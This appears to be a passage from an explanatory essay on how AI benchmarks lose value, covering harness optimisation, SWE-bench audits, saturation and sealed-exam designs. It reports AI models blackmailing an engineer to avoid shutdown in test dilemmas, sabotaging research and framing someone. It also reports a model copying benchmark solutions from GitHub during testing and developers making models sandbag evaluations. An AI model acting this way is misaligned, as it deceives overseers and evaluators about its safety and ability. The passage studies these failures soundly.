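Developers can also optimise an AI agent without retraining the model. They change the software around the model, often called the harness, which includes the agent's instructions, its tools and the code that connects them. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) compared three automatic methods for optimising the harness in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. All three methods started with the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

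The researchers first used each method to tune the agent on an initial set of tasks. They then added new tasks and tested the agent on the full set before tuning it again on that set with the same method.

| Method | Initial tasks, after tuning | All tasks, before more tuning | All tasks, after more tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
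| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

All three methods looked successful after the first round, but on the new tasks, GEPA's agent did slightly worse than the untuned agent. GEPA works by rewriting the agent's instructions, which grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second. Much of the new text consisted of lessons about particular named tasks, which can raise scores on those tasks but are useless or even distracting on others.

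The numbers are small, however. The agents tried each task twice, and the percentages fit an initial set of 12 tasks and a full set of 22. If those counts are right, GEPA's agent had two more successful attempts than the untuned agent on the initial tasks, but one fewer out of 44 on the full set. It therefore probably had about three fewer on the new tasks. The contents of its instructions are stronger evidence of overfitting than the scores.

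Meta Harness had a different problem. In the first round it made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished, and these seem to have helped with the new tasks too. In the second round it added a feature that shortens long, repetitive screen output. That also sounds generally useful, but the agent's score fell by nine points.

The winner, RELAI-VCL, rejects any change that makes the agent fail at something it could already do. Wang and colleagues, who work for its developer, RELAI, argue that gains build on one another only when a method has such a safeguard. The rule is sensible, but the methods also differed in other ways, including which parts of the software they could change, so the study can't show that the safeguard was responsible for its win. The paper also describes RELAI-VCL as the only method with positive transfer to unseen tasks, although Meta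 Harness beat the untuned agent by 11 points on the expanded set.

### Training towards a safety test

A misleading safety score can do more harm than a misleading maths score, because a company that sees a low rate of bad behaviour may conclude that a model is safe to release. Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this.

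They began by training on the test task. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI behaved well. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
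|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows are equally successful on this test. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained to give advice did best. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so the training looked much less like the test.

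The same thing happened in a released product. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The blackmail test therefore gave little warning of Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

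The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, so the training's lack of resemblance to the test can't by itself explain why it worked better. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. They think that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the right action, though they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

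The researchers also used the test scenarios to choose among many versions of their training material, so the 1% for the advice examples may somewhat overstate how well they worked. That makes the audit result more important, but the audit covers a limited set of situations, and the researchers can't rule out failures that none of their tests would detect.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In a companion study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given identical training in good behaviour could then end up with different values, depending on the documents used earlier. A test that resembles the shared examples might not reveal the difference.

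### What makes practice carry over

Whether a model learns something general probably depends on the easiest way to raise its score. GEPA tuned its agent on what seem to have been only a dozen tasks, so a note about one task helped whenever that task came up again. GLM 4.6 trained on 1,000 Corecraft tasks and saw each one once, so a fact about one customer's order didn't help on the next task, but the habit of checking dates could help many times.

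Training on many tasks isn't enough if they are all alike. Anthropic's tens of thousands of dilemmas shared a structure, and a model could do well on them by learning to behave when it recognised that structure. The company got better results in another experiment that used more varied material. It took ordinary harmful requests and added varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need. The users' messages stayed the same, yet the model improved faster on the blackmail test and similar scenarios. Its earlier safety training had consisted mostly of plain conversations, and good behaviour had not fully carried over to situations where the model could act.

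Chen and colleagues' results suggest that transfer also has limits, since practice can help with similar problems and do nothing for distant ones. Anyone claiming that training "generalises" should therefore specify how far. The benefits of training on Corecraft extended at least as far as Toolathlon. Corecraft's own 150 held-out tasks could not have shown this, because they came from the same simulated shop as the training tasks.

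Toolathlon could provide that evidence because Mehta and colleagues had not built their training around it. It may not keep that role for long, because the trained model was still weak at Toolathlon's tasks in system monitoring and in the note-taking program Notion, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that these skills may need their own training environments.

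## Audits: how two leading coding benchmarks lost their value

In 2025, the standard measure of AI programming ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks. OpenAI, which had curated the set, told other developers in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on it and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, it withdrew that recommendation. Both decisions followed audits, in which reviewers check the tasks themselves. Audits can reveal that some tasks were unfair from the start, a problem that new test items and training experiments easily miss.

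### From bug reports to a launch score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a set of coding tasks made from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users there report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, often with new automated tests to confirm that it works. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass.

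Scoring works as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair.
2. It writes a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests.
3. The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Those in the first group failed before the original repair and passed after it. Those in the second passed both before and after, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
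4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

The score is the share of tasks solved. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 1.96%. Jimenez and colleagues also checked for contamination by comparing results on tasks from before and after the start of 2023, and most models did about equally well on both. But this early check could reveal little because the models solved so few tasks. Even when shown the files that needed changing, Claude 2 solved only 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones.

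The scoring rule can reject correct repairs, because the tests come from one particular repair. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue to be fixed is that a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code returns exactly "0-0-0", a value that does not appear in the issue, so a programmer who stopped the crash in another sensible way would fail.

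OpenAI knew about this kind of fault when it created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. Companies soon cited Verified scores in their launch announcements. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. OpenAI also used Verified scores to inform safety decisions, tracking progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing risks from advanced models.

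### The audit of February 2026

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

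They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram-drawing tool to show the types declared in code, and the tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task didn't mention. One pull request had fixed three problems, but the task described only one, so models fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

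The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best system was at 80.9%, so it could have gained only 13 or 14 more tasks, less than half of what the leaders had gained in the previous six months. Tests that fail correct work are probably rare among the other 362 tasks, since o3 solved those consistently.

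The 84% ceiling is approximate, partly because companies didn't all run the same tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of them and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. A model can also exceed the ceiling by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require. OpenAI first suspected this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced that setting. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

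OpenAI then looked for contamination in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, another model questioned them for up to 15 turns to draw out details of the original repair. A judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure the questioner hadn't given the answer away. All three tested models reproduced some repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

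This shows that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI didn't publish an estimate. The company concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming. That is reasonable for the last few points before the ceiling, but not for the whole rise from 2%, since most of the tasks were sound and nothing in the audit suggests that models solved them mainly from memory.

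### A successor that lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng and Da (2025) had designed it to resist contamination and to include longer tasks, some of which could take a professional days. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, but only 731 are public. People added a list of requirements to each task so that models wouldn't have to guess what the tests checked. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses the benchmark to chart progress since GPT-4o.

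The first public warning came one day after OpenAI's recommendation, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the original programmers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their tests, so a correct solution would fail. The added requirements often gave away far more of the original solution than a model needed to pass. Later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

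OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that by then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, which gave a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

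If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. On others, a model might have guessed the hidden details, remembered them or looked them up. The faults on SWE-Bench Pro therefore pushed scores in both directions, and nobody could correct a score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

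### Checking the auditor

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an incentive to blame the task when its model fails. In the first audit, it examined only tasks that its own model often failed, a method more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI published its findings without identifying the tasks it had judged broken, so outsiders can't check them individually.

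On the other hand, OpenAI had curated one of the benchmarks and endorsed the other. It also reported contamination in its own model. Others have since reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI, which had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The most persuasive support comes from Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro and had reason to defend it. In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired public set. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspicious tasks. They corrected instructions that left out something the tests required, and generally discarded a task if the fault was in the tests. To check a corrected instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the team kept the correction only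 if that solution passed. Of the 731 tasks, the team repaired 391 and discarded 89, changing or removing 480 in total.

Those 480 tasks are 66% of the public set, more than twice OpenAI's figure, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. About half of the 480 had problems in the grading software or its setup, such as running an entire project's tests when only a few mattered. Dan and colleagues attribute 212 repairs and removals to faulty instructions or tests. That is 29% of the set, close to OpenAI's estimate.

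Other audits give similar figures but count different things. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for overly strict tests. To find reliable tasks for its own benchmark, *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a language model rate each task's tests out of 100 and rejected tasks whose tests scored below 80.

| Audit | What it counted | Share of the 731 public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks of any kind | 27% |
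| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks of any kind | 34% |
| Dan and colleagues | Faulty instructions or tests | 29% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests stricter than the instructions | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Tests with a low quality rating | 37% |

The auditors may disagree about individual tasks even where their totals match. If Aggarwal and Hu are right that 35% of the tasks have overly strict tests, OpenAI's total for all kinds of faults is too low. But Aggarwal and Hu could not measure how often their method wrongly flags a sound task on SWE-Bench Pro.

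### Does the order survive?

The faults would matter less if they affected all systems equally and left the ranking unchanged, as mostly happened when ImageNet models were tested on harder photographs. Aggarwal and Hu tested this on SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's instructions and tests, and asked whether every correct solution by a competent programmer would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks whose quality was already known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmark, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. The 30 highest-scoring entries on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

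To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests wherever they required something the issue left open. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. For comparison, they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed.

If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, and 28 would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains upper bounds, since a loosened test can also pass a wrong patch. They also cite SWE-ABS, an earlier study whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries. All 30 changed rank. The original tests were too strict in some places and too lenient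 in others, so neither the scores nor the exact order of the leaders can be trusted.

### Old faults that began to matter

A simple formula shows why faults that were present in 2023 did most of their damage later. Suppose that a share $f$ of the tasks has tests that reject correct work. A model solves a share $a$ of the sound tasks and passes a share $g$ of the faulty ones by guessing or remembering what the tests require. Its score is

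$$S=(1-f)\,a+f\,g$$

OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Verified give an $f$ of about 0.164. Two early models that could solve 10% and 20% of the sound tasks, and none of the faulty ones, would score about 8% and 17%. Both scores are too low, but they are in the right order and still far apart.

When two models are much stronger, the faulty tasks can decide which ranks first. If Model A solves 97% of the sound tasks and 5% of the faulty ones, it scores 81.9%. If Model B solves 95% and 20%, it scores 82.7% and ranks first, even though A is better at the work the benchmark was meant to measure. This can happen because models near the ceiling barely differ on the sound tasks.

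Contamination makes this worse. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, because they had information that the issue description left out. As models got better at programming, the differences between leading scores came to depend more on memory, so what the benchmark measured in the top models changed even though the tasks and scoring rule stayed the same.

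Faults also came to light late on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 45 tasks that ask an agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Once agents scored near the maximum, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read records of the agents' attempts and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts to the answer (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*). Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. Dan and colleagues likewise found 39 suspicious tasks only by watching strong agents fail, after a comparison of the instructions with the tests had missed them.

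### What came from being a target

These benchmarks lost their value because of faulty grading, contamination and real progress. Optimisation didn't cause the faulty grading. The tests came from pull requests that programmers had written for other purposes, and would have been just as strict or lenient if nobody had competed on them. But competition brought systems sooner to the level where the faults mattered, and it gave developers a reason to work on the last failures, which were the worst ones to learn from.

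Contamination is only partly a result of a benchmark being a target. Developers train on public code because it teaches models to program, and that code includes the original fixes whether or not a benchmark uses them. When a benchmark becomes well known, people also discuss its tasks and post solutions online, which adds to the exposure. None of these audits shows that a company deliberately trained on the answers.

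Models can also copy solutions during the test, which is a separate problem from remembering them. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, it still solved 237 of them. The 114 it no longer solved are worth almost 16 points, more than the gap between the strongest and weakest of the 11 systems they later tested on the repaired set. Training that rewards passing tests could encourage copying, but the result doesn't show where the model learned it.

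The repaired set offers the best evidence of real progress. With network access closed and the known faults removed, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, solved 97.5%, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Some of the improvement over earlier results came from the repairs. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with corrected instructions, including 18 that every system had failed before the correction. All the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards.

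These scores could still include some memorised solutions, because the public repairs are older than the models. But the scores make it hard to argue that faulty tests and copying explain most of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro. They also show that fixing a benchmark may not restore its ability to rank the leading systems. Dan and colleagues selected a harder set of 51 tasks, but even that set did not separate the top four.

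Nadgir and colleagues reached a similar result. They corrected CORE-Bench Hard and found that the best agent scored 100%, with the next four at 97.4%. To see whether agents had merely adapted to the benchmark, they also tested 12 agents on 19 tasks, mostly from fields it hadn't covered, such as physics and engineering. The scores ranged from 84% to 100%. With so few tasks, the test could miss a large drop in ability, but the agents had clearly learned more than the original questions.

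That test checked for what Nadgir and colleagues call benchmark-specific adaptation, the effect most directly tied to a benchmark's use as a target. Developers watch an agent fail, then adjust its instructions, tools or time limits until it passes. OpenAI's audits could not detect this adaptation or training on the test task, because both can raise a score even when every task is fair.

### How common the faults are

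Companies kept publishing the scores after these problems were known. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-Bench Pro score with a footnote about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Both companies also reported results on internal coding tests, which outsiders cannot audit.

The makers of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, chose to repair it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit that examined each task's instructions alongside records of past attempts and user complaints. The maintainers reviewed the proposed repairs and included the ones they accepted in version 2.1.

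Broader audits suggest that many other benchmarks need the same treatment. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found 219 distinct flaws that could let a system score without doing the work. Many of the flaws could be fixed, and on four of the benchmarks, automatic repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

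The largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to inspect the instructions, software and grading of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Human reviewers checked 56 of these findings and fully agreed with 73%, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

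Coding was among the least faulty areas, with major problems in 14.1% of tasks. The rate was 41.5% for medical benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, where grading is often more complicated than running a program's tests. Developers of safe models also hope for scores near the end of the scale, such as a misbehaviour rate close to zero, where a few faulty items can affect the score more than all the others.

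## Comparing designs: ways to keep measure and target apart

Developers can prepare for a benchmark's tasks even after its makers fix the faulty ones. To keep scores informative while companies compete over them, benchmark makers can hide the test items, replace them regularly, or test systems on long pieces of professional work. These designs cost money or make the results harder to check, so the choice between them depends on what people will use the score to decide.

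### From "better" to "good enough"

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All used scores to compare models. Bad scores tended to influence decisions more than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a good result did not guarantee that a company would deploy a model.

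The groups differed in how they judged an improvement. For researchers, a higher score was often the goal, and one interviewee said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy work also had to know whether the better model was good enough. An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. Those scores might be far too low for real use, or very good if people score only 60%. Many interviewees who had to make this judgment wrote their own tests. One of them, citing Goodhart's law, avoided reporting a single overall number because developers would optimise it.

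The study had nineteen participants, whom the researchers found largely through professional networks and social media, so it can show how benchmark users think but not how common each view is. The sample also included few people who had rejected benchmarks altogether.

Inflated scores are a bigger problem for a regulator than for a developer. Suppose two systems would answer 78% and 74% of fresh questions correctly, but familiarity with the test raises both scores by six points, to 84% and 80%. A developer choosing between them still picks the better one, but a regulator who requires 80% approves both, although neither would reach 80% on fresh questions.

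Regulators already rely on absolute scores. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, benchmarks are expected to inform accuracy requirements for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The second use reverses the usual incentive, because developers have extra duties for models in the systemic-risk class and may therefore prefer a low score. The review cites evidence that developers can program models to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Hiding the questions offers little protection, because a model only needs to recognise the type of question to underperform on it.

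### Which benchmarks keep working?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for designs that help a benchmark to go on separating the leading models. They took 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that large developers had cited repeatedly in their reports, and analysed 14 properties, such as age, size, language and who wrote the questions. They then measured saturation with an index:

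$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If the top five models tie, $S$ is 1, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks $S$ was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and on 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

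| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to test data | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference | Very few private benchmarks |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No meaningful difference | – |
| Question templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference | – |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more often saturated | English-only are 16 months older on average |
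| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | Faulty ones more often saturated | Faulty ones are 21 months older on average |
| Who wrote the items | Experts, crowdworkers or software | Expert-written less saturated at similar ages | The groups differ greatly in age |

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed the properties together, only age and size had consistent effects. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those up to two years old to 54.5% among those over five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the gaps between models narrow as developers repeatedly optimise against an unchanging test. But older tests were usually written for weaker models, so the same pattern would appear if models had simply improved.

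The effect of size is partly built into the index. More items make the standard error smaller, which raises $R$ and lowers $S$, so a large benchmark can look less saturated than a small one with identical scores. That is reasonable, because a larger test separates models more finely, but it isn't independent evidence about what makes benchmarks last.

The count of 29 also depends on a choice about the margin of error. Test sizes ranged from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands. To keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt n$. This turns the 500 problems of MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, into about 22. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With all 500 problems counted, the same scores would give 0.14, or low saturation. When the researchers used full test sizes throughout,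 only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), so the index, like many of the benchmarks it describes, is more reliable for ranking than for absolute levels.

According to the abstract, expert curation makes benchmarks more resilient and public test data has no effect. The results only weakly support the first claim. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, had lasted a long time. But the researchers list age as a confounder for this comparison, and expert authorship doesn't guarantee resilience, since experts also wrote MATH-500.

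The finding about hidden data is weaker still, because it depends on only four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, a 95% interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Hiding test data could have no effect on saturation, or a large one that would probably go undetected in a sample this small.

Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether hiding test items works. Items are hidden to keep their answers out of training data, so that a score of 90% means the model can answer 90% of such questions. If every leading model learns to do the task, even a perfectly hidden test will saturate, and its scores will still be accurate. Akhtar and colleagues are right to warn benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone as a long-term defence against saturation, but that doesn't mean secrecy fails to protect against contamination.

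An observational study can cast doubt on a sweeping claim, such as the claim that open-ended questions always last longer than multiple choice, but it can't easily show what would have happened if a benchmark's makers had chosen another design. For example, people who expect intense competition have more reason to hide their data, so private benchmarks may face more pressure than public ones from the start. A fair comparison requires randomly assigning similar items to be public or private.

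### A public set beside a private one

A benchmark maker can set up that comparison by writing one pool of items, publishing a random part and keeping the rest private. Developers use the public items to find and fix their systems' mistakes, and the organiser uses the private ones to check the result. Cruz and Aji (2026) point out in *LLM Olympiad* that some benchmarks already have separate public and private test sets, citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

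Suppose a maker has 1,000 items, publishes 700 and seals 300. The main cost is precision. For a system that answers 80% correctly, the 95% margin of error on $n$ items is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}}$$

which is 2.5 points on all 1,000 items but 4.5 points on the sealed 300. A regulator who requires 80% accuracy, and accepts a 5% risk of approving a system that is just below the line, would have to ask for a score of about 84% on the sealed set, compared with 82% on the full one. Some systems that meet the standard would fail as a result.

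Now suppose a system scores 85% on the public items and 80% on the sealed ones. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

$$\frac{0.85-0.80}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.85\times0.15}{700}+\dfrac{0.80\times0.20}{300}}}\approx1.9$$

This is just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. With an even split of 500 and 500 items, the statistic would be 2.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap, the maker would need about 900 items in each part. An organiser who checks many systems should also expect false alarms. If 20 systems had no special familiarity with the public items and their errors were independent, there would be a more than 40% chance that at least one would show a gap this large in favour of the public items.

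A gap between the public and private scores would show that the developer's work on the public items didn't fully carry over to the private ones. But training on similar questions would raise both scores and leave no gap. Cruz and Aji make the same objection, that developers can over-optimise for the task even when one test set is private.

The private set also becomes less private with use, unless the organiser limits feedback as the Ladder does. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees kept his test data unpublished and made sure that the companies whose models he tested would not keep the data or train on it. Outsiders have to trust such assurances. They also have to trust the organiser, because they can't inspect the items for faults.

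### Replacing the questions

A benchmark maker who keeps replacing the questions can publish every item and still test models on new ones. LiveBench, for example, regularly draws new questions from recent sources. Each new set protects against memorised answers only for a while, so the maker has to keep producing more.

Renewing a benchmark's questions makes it harder to follow progress over time. If the best score is 70% in June and 75% in December, the models may have improved or the December questions may be easier. To find out, the benchmark's maker can test the June models on the December questions, as long as those models are still available. The maker can also keep some questions in both editions, but developers will have had six months to study them.

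Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in two regularly renewed benchmarks. LiveBench had a saturation index of 0.99. Its first and fifth models were about 1.1 points apart, though the leaders scored only 79%. Even on all 1,000 items, that gap is 0.6 standard errors. The evidence that LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with an index of 0.77, is saturated is much less convincing. Its top five models spanned 3.9 points, or about 2.9 standard errors on the full 1,000 items, so its scores could still distinguish the first model from the fifth.

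Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless recommend renewing benchmarks. Their main example of a renewed benchmark that resists saturation is Dynabench, where people try to write questions that current models get wrong, but Dynabench isn't among the 60 benchmarks they analysed. Renewal is a sensible defence against leaked answers, but their data don't show that it keeps the leading models distinguishable. LiveBench suggests that it may not when the new questions are much like the old ones.

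### A sealed exam for finished systems

Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" in which both the questions and the type of task would be new. Researchers would submit tasks in confidence, and a committee would choose among them and lock the final set. Developers would then commit to a finished system before seeing any tasks. The organisers would run every system with the same software and settings, then publish the tasks, scoring code and results. Entrants would know the rules in advance, including the time limit for each question and the maximum answer length, but not the type of task, such as extracting facts from a report or solving a reasoning problem.

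A company could still build 27 private versions of a model, but it would have to choose one without knowing how any of them did on the exam. It also couldn't train for a task type it didn't know was coming. Train-before-test equalises preparation by giving every model the same practice, whereas the Olympiad tries to do so by giving them none. Once the organisers publish the tasks, developers can practise on them, so each task would serve first as a measure and later as a target.

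Secrecy requires safeguards against the organisers as well as the entrants. Before the exam, the organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Task writers would ideally not enter systems in the same round. If the organisers found a scoring error, they would have to disclose it, correct it and retest every system.

These safeguards work best for models that organisers can run on their own computers. A company that offers its model only over the internet could change it during the exam, or let it use undisclosed tools, without the organisers noticing. Cruz and Aji would ask such companies to promise not to update the model, and would report their results separately as less certain. The design is therefore weakest for many of the leading commercial models, the ones a regulator is most likely to ask about.

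*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. Heavy spending could also raise scores on a sealed exam, so Cruz and Aji would set spending limits in advance and publish them next to the scores.

For a first trial, they suggest 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each. That is enough questions to measure a system's performance on each task, but very few tasks for judging general ability. Suppose system A beats system B on 60% of all the tasks the committee could have chosen. In an exam with seven tasks, B would win most of them 29% of the time. Neither adding questions to each task nor using an aggregation rule that resists manipulation would change that, because the error comes from the choice of tasks.

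Nobody outside the committee could look for faulty questions until the results were published. Cruz and Aji cite a cleaned version of the GSM8K mathematics test to show how much such faults can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many. Publishing the tasks afterwards would let outsiders find such problems, though perhaps only after companies had advertised their rankings.

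The trial's timetable runs about three to four months from the first call for tasks to the release of the results. An annual exam can't guide daily development, and its scores may soon be out of date. Nobody had held an Olympiad when Cruz and Aji wrote their proposal, so the arguments for it rest on problems with existing benchmarks, not on evidence that the exam would solve them.

### Experts and paid work

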